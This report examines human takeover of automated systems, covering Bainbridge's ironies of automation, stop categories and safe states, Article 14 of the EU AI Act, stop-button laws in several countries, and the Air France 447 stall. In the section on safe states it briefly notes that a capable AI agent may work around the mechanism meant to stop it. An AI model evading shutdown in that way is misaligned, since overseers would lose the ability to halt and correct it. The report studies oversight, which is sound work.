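# Human-oversight and stop-button rules for AI, tested against failed takeovers in aviation and industry

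## Taking over from an automatic system: background

Automatic systems fly airliners, hold chemical plants at the right temperature and pressure, and steer some cars. Nearly all of them depend on a person to step in when they fail or meet conditions their designers did not foresee. In a takeover, a person assumes control of a process that an automatic system was running, either by choice or because the system handed it back. Lawmakers have begun to write takeovers into the rules for artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that a person be able to intervene in or stop a "high-risk" AI system, meaning one in a category subject to the Act's strictest requirements.

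Engineers and psychologists were studying takeovers decades before that, mostly in aviation and in the process industries, which refine oil, make chemicals and generate power. The automation in those fields largely follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas much current AI gets its behaviour from training on data. That difference matters much more for how a machine will fail than for how long a person needs to make sense of an alarm.

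### Stopping, overriding and running by hand

"Intervention" covers three acts that require different things of a person. At a waterworks where an automatic system sets the dose of disinfectant, an operator can stop the system with a stop function (any button, switch or procedure that interrupts an automatic system). The operator can also leave the system running but override one output, by rejecting the dose for this hour and entering another. Or the operator can run the process by hand, reading the instruments and setting the dose repeatedly until the system is back in service.

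Stopping the system is the easiest way to take over and perhaps the easiest to misjudge, because water keeps flowing through the treatment plant after the dosing stops. To override the system, an operator needs a good reason to think it is wrong on one point. Running the plant by hand requires all the skills of the job for as long as the fault lasts.

The acts also overlap. A pilot who switches off the autopilot stops an automatic system and immediately begins to fly by hand. A law that provides for the switch covers only the start of that task.

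### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of the later thinking about takeovers goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge writes that a designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

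Automation first deprives operators of practice, and their skill in judging how much to adjust a process, and when, fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether the process is swinging because of a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Former manual operators monitored the automatic plants of 1983, and Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would not have.

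The operator monitors instead of practising, and people monitor badly. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether they look acceptable.

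Control returns to the operator when conditions are abnormal. Something is probably wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions, and the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, and anyone who has to act at once does so on minimal information. Bainbridge notes that manual operators, by contrast, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

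Bainbridge argued this without running an experiment to test it. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals. The quarter to half an hour describes what operators did before a shift and is not a measured minimum for a takeover. Later researchers have tested the claim about fading skill directly, most thoroughly on airline pilots. The argument applies fairly well to AI because it depends on the person's practice and attention, and hardly at all on how the machine reaches its outputs. Bainbridge also held that if people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. This part may apply even more strongly to AI, because systems trained on data seldom work that way.

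There are still good reasons to keep a human operator. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a paper for a process safety congress, calls human response a potentially great safeguard because a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Instruments fail too. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) borrows Bainbridge's term to argue more broadly that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though few of their remedies (training, procedures, automation) would work without people who adapt.

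Bainbridge proposed keeping operators and restoring their practice at manual control. They could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is not feasible, they need a simulator, which must be very realistic if they are to learn fast and accurate reactions. No one can program a simulator with a fault that no one has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

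### The time condition

People who work without time pressure, Bainbridge concludes, can be impressive problem solvers, and they are less effective under it. So a great deal depends on two intervals. Time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the moment after which intervention no longer prevents harm. Time required is the time people need to notice, diagnose, decide and act, plus the time the process needs to respond. A takeover can succeed only if

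detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process response < time available

Suppose an alarm sounds ten minutes before a tank overflows. The operator takes one minute to notice it, four to find out whether the level or the sensor is at fault, one to decide what to do, and one to reach the control. The valve takes another two minutes to close, so it closes one minute before the tank would overflow. If the diagnosis took six minutes instead of four, the valve would close a minute too late, even if the operator made no mistakes.

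PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, defines process safety time, a term used by designers of automatic shutdowns, as the time from the initial failure until the plant reaches the conditions for a dangerous event. The shutdown system has only the part that remains after the process crosses the setting that triggers it. Similarly, an operator has only the time that remains after the alarm. Automation can shorten this time without anyone noticing. Bainbridge points out that a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault also hides it, so the trend may become visible only when it is past control. Automation also reduces the operator's practice, so diagnosis takes longer when there may be less time for it.

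Bainbridge based design rules on how quickly a process fails. If the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures between these speeds, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until nearly automatic. When the response requires more separate actions than a person can perform in the time available, the machine should perform some of them.

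A rule that only requires a person to be able to intervene doesn't specify what they should do or how quickly. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, attributes a disproportionate share of process safety incidents to cases where the required actions went wrong or came too late. It recommends that plants define the action they expect from the operator and the time allowed for it, then validate both.

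### Safe states

A person who takes over in time can still do harm by stopping something that should have kept going. A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm, given the equipment and people still acting on it. A vessel that is safe only while a cooling pump runs is therefore not in a safe state once the pump has lost power.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses the escalator as the simple case. The hazard is easy to see, anyone may press the red button, and people can still use a stopped escalator as a staircase. How it stops still matters, because an emergency stop takes effect at once and can make riders fall, while the "glide stop" used for ordinary halts slows the steps gradually.

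A stop button can also be obvious, safe and open to everyone and still go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign caused the quicker response.

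Stopping a chemical reactor abruptly can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operator wanted to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Plants therefore shut down in a set order, which engineers work out in advance and partly automate. Sensors and shutdown valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and commonly also when power or a signal is lost. When a federal court in the United States halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, it must allow the work to cease "in a safe and orderly manner".

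A crew cannot make an aircraft in flight safe by switching things off, because the safe state is on the ground and they must keep flying to reach it. Bainbridge uses aircraft as the example of a process that a person or an automatic system must stabilise rather than shut down.

AI agents, which carry out tasks through other programs, are also hard to stop cleanly because they leave scheduled jobs and sent instructions behind when they halt. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn. Perez also notes that a capable agent may work around the mechanism meant to stop it, a problem absent from older cases such as trains, where only momentum resists stopping.

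### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Machine builders have long had terms for these differences. The international standard IEC 60204-1, whose British edition is BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018), sorts stop functions by what happens to the power driving the machine's moving parts.

- **Category 0** removes the power immediately. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop: a heavy wheel with no brake, for example, simply coasts until it comes to rest.
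- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to a halt, and removes it afterwards.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on, as when a robot arm holds a load in position.

An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. As an exception, the standard allows the power to stay on after the halt if cutting it would create a new risk, provided that the equipment monitors the stopped condition and safely removes the power if that condition fails. An emergency stop must also override every other function in every operating mode, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

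ISO 13850, published in Britain as BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people or damage to the machine or the work in progress. The standard covers all machines except those that people hold or operate by hand and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. In its 2024 guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, the European Commission explains that the second exception might apply when a machine cannot stop faster than it normally does without becoming unstable or breaking apart. The Commission adds that some functions, such as cooling and dust extraction, must keep running after an emergency stop where safety depends on them.

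Machinery engineers treat the emergency stop as a supplement to other safety measures. IEC 60204-1 classes it as a complementary measure, not a primary means of reducing risk, and the Machinery Directive requires it to back up guards and other protective devices without replacing them. Both documents cover machines with moving parts and a power supply. They have no ready-made category for a system that approves loans, and for one that runs a water treatment works, they cover the pumps but not the town's water. They do require a designer to decide what stopping does to the machine, which the term "stop button" leaves unspecified.

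### Three questions

An investigator can put three questions to any takeover, and a lawmaker can put them to any rule that relies on one.

1. Was the operator competent for this situation? Competence in the routine job does not answer this, and neither does competence that the operator had before years of monitoring.
2. Was there enough time, counting from the first sign that the operator could have used and including the time the process needed to respond?
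3. What state did the stop or handover leave, and who or what had to keep working for that state to remain safe?

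## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires and leaves open

Article 14 of the AI Act is the European Union's general rule on how people should be able to take over from AI. No company has had to comply with it yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 rather than 2 August 2026. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers must comply from 2 August 2028. For now, people can assess Article 14 only from its wording and from evidence in other settings about what overseers can do.

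### When AI in a plant counts as high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk through several routes, one of which is Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 says these components directly protect people or the installation but are not needed for the installation to function. (Recitals are numbered explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties.) Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. An AI controller that sets the disinfectant dose all day is harder to classify, because a wrong dose can injure people but the waterworks cannot function without dosing. The list does not include refineries, chemical works or oil pipelines.

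An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by an EU product law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Machinery was due to come under Article 14 this way, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved it to a section of Annex I where the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. Instead, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

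Those requirements must reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use AI. The maker of an AI-controlled press will therefore have to provide for human oversight, but the AI Act will not oblige the factory to assign that oversight to someone competent. General workplace safety law may fill part of the gap. Aircraft were already outside the Act's direct rules, but the Commission must take the same design requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI.

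### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its displays and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Most of the article lists things that an overseer must be able to do, and the word "effectively" is a regulator's best ground for asking whether they work.

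Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore partly a backup for those requirements, as an emergency stop on a machine is a backup for its guards.

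Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a water utility.

Paragraph 4 turns to the overseer, the person to whom the deployer assigns oversight. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables this person, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

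- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automatic system's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

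Clause (d) covers overriding and clause (e) covers stopping. No clause mentions running the process by hand.

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers set no comparable rule on the number of people or the order of events for other uses, such as running a gas network.

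Clause (e), the stop-button rule, requires that the overseer be able to intervene *or* interrupt. Under a literal reading, a provider could satisfy it with a control that changes the dose and leave out the stop function. Perez reads the clause more naturally, as a requirement that people be able to interrupt the system. The words about a safe state apply only to interrupting, so the clause sets no condition for the state a partial intervention leaves the system in.

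The Act also leaves unclear what has to be safe when "the system", meaning the AI system, halts. Suppose an AI controller at a waterworks raises the disinfectant dose tenfold and the overseer presses stop. The software saves its data and shuts down properly, but the pump keeps running at the last rate it received. The provider has complied if only the AI system has to be safe, but not if the halt must also protect health and safety, which paragraph 2 makes the purpose of oversight. The second reading is more sensible, but the Act does not settle the matter. As Perez points out, it neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system reaches one. Clause (e) also does not require the provider to specify what takes over from an AI system that was keeping a process stable.

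The problem is greater with AI agents. Perez lists six places where someone could halt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms often control these. If the model's provider stops the model, the agent's program keeps running. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may try another. The Act requires "the system" to halt but does not specify which of these stops would count.

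### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The provider must build the capability and document it. Annex IV of the Act requires a technical file that assesses what oversight measures the system needs, and the file must be complete before the system goes on the market. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe those measures to the deployer. Perez considers both provisions weak support for a working stop, because they operate before anyone uses the system and the only technical measures they single out are those that help people interpret its output. The provider of a dosing controller must therefore explain how to read its recommendations and mention the stop function, but is not expressly required to explain how long a stop takes or what keeps running afterwards.

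Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the water utility, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Recital 73, which explains Article 14, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market. Where appropriate, those measures should "guarantee" that the overseer has the same competence, training and authority. This is a strange requirement, because a provider can specify what training the utility's night shift needs but cannot ensure that the shift gets it. The recital also calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene".

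Article 26(5) separately requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Suspending use is a management decision more than a control-room action. A utility might suspend a system after a week of odd dosing figures, and would then have to run the works some other way, which Article 26(5) does not cover. Perez objects that the deployer judges for itself whether it must suspend use, relies on instructions that the provider wrote, and gets no independent means of discovering the risk.

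No public authority can stop a system directly, but a national market surveillance authority can order a provider to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous one, and a recall can include disabling it for existing users. Perez counts four actors with some power to halt a system (the overseer, the deployer, the provider and the authority) and finds that the Act connects them mainly through duties to notify one another. The Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

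A utility can also become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it or putting its own name on it. The firm that trained the model and still operates it must then cooperate with the utility and give it information and reasonable technical access. In Perez's view, this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

### Competence and time

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence but doesn't specify any qualification, hours of practice, refresher course or test. Article 14(4) gives some idea of what an overseer must know, but everything on its list concerns the AI system. A person could meet all of it and still be unable to run a waterworks after pressing stop. This hardly matters for a hiring tool, because a recruiter who distrusts the ranking can go back to reading applications. In a plant, an overseer who presses stop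 may immediately need manual skills they haven't used for months or years.

In an opinion issued while the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that people who trust AI over their own judgement "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Bainbridge made a very similar argument about operators who only monitor. The Parliament proposed safety by design, together with oversight based on appropriate training. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the final recitals no longer contain the passage.

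The Act is even less specific about time. It sets no response time for an overseer and does not require the provider to calculate one. The phrase "without undue delay" in Article 26(5) grammatically applies to the deployer's notices, not to the suspension. The deadlines the Act does set are in days. An authority can give a company up to fifteen working days to correct a dangerous system. A provider has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for the most serious categories. These deadlines are suited to organisations and do not cover the minutes in which an operator has to find out whether a sensor or a pump has failed. Some older safety rules, such as those for nuclear plants, do address that interval.

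Suppose an AI controller can make an error that becomes irreversible after thirty seconds, but an attentive overseer needs a minute to recognise it and reach the stop function. The provider can point to clause (e) because the system has a stop button. A regulator could correctly answer that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, but would first need to know both figures, which the Act does not expressly require anyone to produce.

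### Leaving it to context and standards

The drafters could reply that Article 14 covers exam-marking software and credit scoring as well as pressure monitors, so no single response time or training standard could suit them all. Phrases such as "commensurate" and "appropriate and proportionate" allow the requirement to vary. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, the provider's risk management system, which the Act also requires, is supposed to help determine what level of oversight is "effective" for the product, and technical standards are supposed to supply guidance. In its request for those standards, the European Commission notes that providers must apply the requirements in light of a system's purpose and the state of the art. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* extends this approach by proposing criteria for matching human oversight to the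 severity and uncertainty of a risk.

It would be hard for the Act to set one time limit for every system. A ten-minute limit would mean nothing for a credit score and might be far too long for a gas valve. But the Act could have required each provider to state how long an overseer has to intervene in each foreseeable failure, and what condition a stop leaves the system in. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers already recommends something like this to plants. A careful provider may well put such figures in the technical file, but a careless one can justify leaving them out because Article 14 does not mention them.

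The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, partly fills the gap. DIN, the German standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Human oversight was earlier in part 1 of the series, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still placed it there in February. The table of contents has headings for "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload, testing for automation bias and "safe state transition". It sorts oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. The drafters have therefore noticed the questions about time and end state that the Act leaves open.

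The draft may not answer these questions fully. Its clauses on reaction time and safe states each take up less than a page. The British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the document as not specific to any sector and mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. Such a general standard can tell a provider to work out a reaction time, but it can hardly set one for disinfectant dosing. The draft has a heading on competence for the people who review biometric matches, while the nearest heading for other overseers concerns training material. The text can still change. Following the final version will be voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

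The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help a company decide whether its system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply is still to follow. Under the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person to the process, because human oversight is a condition of compliance and has no effect on the classification.

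Spain's AI supervisory agency has gone further in a non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). In one example, an insulin pump's faulty sensor leads the AI system to propose the wrong dose, which the patient takes because no doctor has checked it. The agency accepts that a person often cannot, or should not, take part in every decision. Its rule of thumb is that the less oversight people can exercise, the more checking and governance the system needs. This is a sensible reading of "commensurate", and it would push the provider of a very fast system towards automatic safeguards instead of a stop button.

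### Critics and defenders

Ben Green made the broadest criticism, of human oversight in general, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them. Green also argued that the policies do harm by reassuring the public, since a government can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the person who supervises it. Green would make agencies produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm. Because the survey covers government algorithms, many of which inform decisions about individuals, it applies most directly to the welfare and policing systems in Annex III. It applies less directly to control rooms, where operators can check the machine against alarms and physical measurements.

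Legal scholars have asked who is supposed to act. Lena Enqvist, whom Perez quotes, writes that the Act "vests much trust in providers". Perez reviewed roughly 130 sources, including Enqvist's article and Melanie Fink's commentary on Article 14, and concluded that legal work on stopping AI lags behind the engineering. Scholars of oversight have paid much less attention to who may order a stop, and on what evidence, than to the roles people play in automated decisions.

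As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that clause (b) makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace and the provider's design is only one of its causes. Others are individual, motivational and organisational, such as a heavy workload, and these are mostly under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine, an authority would need to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions about people nobody knows this. This objection has less force in a plant where, for example, a laboratory can measure the chlorine in the water.

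People who are aware of a bias can also still fail to resist it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The trial shows that trained people can follow a machine into mistakes, but because the figure is a share of errors, it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether the AI helped them overall. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that Article 14 demands a capability that regulators can hardly verify. An inspector can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person would overrule the system when necessary. According to Bauer, this capability decays when the system is good, because the overseer then has little to correct.

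*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways a regulator could test human oversight. An auditor could work through a checklist, checking, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its oversight is ineffective. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice its errors, intervene when they should and override the right outputs. This would measure effectiveness, but it takes specialists and money, the results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

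Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper reports no trial of either method. They also warn that without concrete standards a company could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight. Their case for experiments looks strongest for AI in industrial plants, where outcomes are easier to judge than those of a hiring tool. Many plants already train operators on simulators, so a provider could inject a fault, time the response and see whether the tank overflows.

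Defenders of Article 14 can answer much of this criticism. The article requires a system that people can effectively oversee, and a system whose overseers cannot intervene in time does not meet that requirement, even if it has a person assigned to it or a stop button. Baum and Laux (2026) take a similar view of legal oversight generally in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, where they say it demands "genuine preparedness and capacity for effective intervention", which is more than having a person in a position to intervene. On that view, the critics have mostly described ways of breaking the rule, and the checklist problem would be the fault of lazy enforcement rather than of the law.

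Baum and Laux also describe how people can control systems that act too fast for them to intervene. A car's automatic emergency braking acts before the driver could correct it, but a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance, watch how it performs and adjust it again. They count this as a form of human control, but leave open whether any particular case would meet a legal standard of oversight. Setting limits beforehand may well be the best protection for processes that fail in seconds. But it doesn't fit well with clause (e), which is about intervening in a system's operation, so a provider who relied on it would have to rely heavily on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate".

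The defence holds up as an interpretation of the law, but it is weak in practice because it relies on the word "effectively" in place of a stated time, a tested overseer and a defined end state. Although a court can apply the word after an accident, a provider and an inspector looking at the same stop button beforehand can disagree in good faith about whether it is enough.

### Stop rules in other countries

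Most other legislatures have done less than the EU. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean statute and Vietnam's AI law. The other four apply to a service or its use, for instance by suspending a chatbot service or revoking a licence.

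The figure of seven in forty slightly exaggerates the scarcity. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, which do not bind anyone as a statute does. Counting only national, state and EU instruments, and treating the chatbot laws as one, gives seven in sixteen. Only three provisions can halt a running system, however the instruments are counted.

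The table sets those three beside two American proposals that did not become law.

| Provision | Who can bring about the stop | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) | The overseer; the deployer, by suspending use | None for the button; reason to consider that the system may present a risk, for suspension | Applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 |
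| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency, by a request that the recipient must obey unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers; state agencies, by order | A serious incident | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions that the developer sets out in advance | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
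| United States, AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by order to the developer | An incident of a kind that the bill defines | Introduced on 23 July 2026; in a House subcommittee in early October |

Korea's law lets officials demand an emergency shutdown under a clear and urgent trigger. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official may order a stop that the system cannot perform. The EU requires providers to build the function but gives no official the power to use it. Korea's newer AI statute, in force since January 2026, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign human oversight but doesn't add a power to halt a running system.

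Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws in allocating responsibility. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, deployers and users must record and report the incident, and state agencies can order a suspension. For a plant, these measures come late because they apply after an incident has happened, whereas an overseer with a stop function is supposed to prevent one.

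The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers above certain computing-power and revenue thresholds to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. According to Perez, no earlier American proposal would have let a public authority halt a system already running. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

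SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" covering the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. None of the three laws that apply to a running system has a comparable requirement. A utility that depends on an AI system to keep water safe would have good reason to want one, because a shutdown could itself endanger its customers.

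## Two A330 crews handed control: Air France 447 and Qantas 72

Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to detect malfunctions and interpret a system's output correctly. Two Airbus A330 accidents show how hard that can be, even for professionals at the controls. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 dived twice without any command from its pilots, who landed it with 12 people seriously injured. Eight months later an Air France A330 stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In both cases wrong flight data led the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots had to fly by hand while true and false warnings sounded.

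### Control laws and stalls

When a pilot takes over from an A330's autopilot, other automation stays active. The aircraft is "fly-by-wire", meaning the pilot moves a sidestick and flight-control computers work out how far to move the elevators and other control surfaces. The computers follow a "control law", a set of rules that fixes what a stick movement does and which limits the computers enforce.

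One of those limits concerns the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Under normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the speed readings disagree too much, the computers switch to alternate law, which lacks this protection. The pilots then have to rely on a stall warning, a synthetic voice followed by a cricket sound. They have no display of the angle of attack.

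Three air data inertial reference units supply the computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and the aircraft's orientation. Each works independently and has its own speed probe, so the computers can compare the readings and reject one that differs from the others.

### Air France 447, second by second

French investigators reconstructed the Air France flight from its two recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed in 2011. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left for a rest break at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, leaving two copilots to fly at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, through a belt of tropical storms. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that the computers can calculate speed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, so the autopilot disconnected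 and the computers switched to alternate law.

The table counts from the disconnection at 2:10:05. The "flying copilot" sat on the right and the "monitoring copilot" on the left.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The flying copilot takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and then mentions alternate law. |
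| 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet, has lost about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and now sounds continuously. The flying copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 92 | The monitoring copilot takes control. The flying copilot takes it back almost at once. |
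| 97 | The captain returns. |
| 100 | The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 117 | The flying copilot says "I have no more displays". |
| About 132 | The flying copilot lowers the nose. The speed readings become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| 207 | The flying copilot says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. |
| 252 | The ground proximity warnings sound. |
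| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The original fault made the left-hand display wrong for only 29 seconds, and according to BEA, ice crystals generally block a probe for only a minute or two. The aircraft did not need to climb, but within ten seconds the copilot flying it raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees, its angle in cruise, to 11 degrees. At one point the aircraft was climbing at 7,000 feet per minute, which it could do only by losing speed.

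The aircraft had little speed to spare. At that height and speed, only about 1.5 degrees separate the normal angle of attack from the one that sets off the stall warning. The crew had just selected a slightly lower speed, so the engines were running at 84% on the usual measure when level flight needed 95%. When the automatic thrust disconnected, the engines stayed locked at that setting until the crew intervened. The crew took over an aircraft that was short of thrust, close to its limits and starting to roll.

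The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. His requests partly worked. After 44 seconds, the pitch had decreased to about 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The stall warning returned two seconds later, and the flying copilot pulled back again.

### Warnings the Air France crew could not use

None of the three pilots mentioned the stall warning, so BEA had to infer whether they noticed or believed it. They may not have noticed it, because an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds and the monitoring copilot was busy calling the captain back. Or they may have heard it but not believed it, since it had already sounded twice and stopped. Other crews who had lost their speed readings often told investigators that they had doubted the stall warning.

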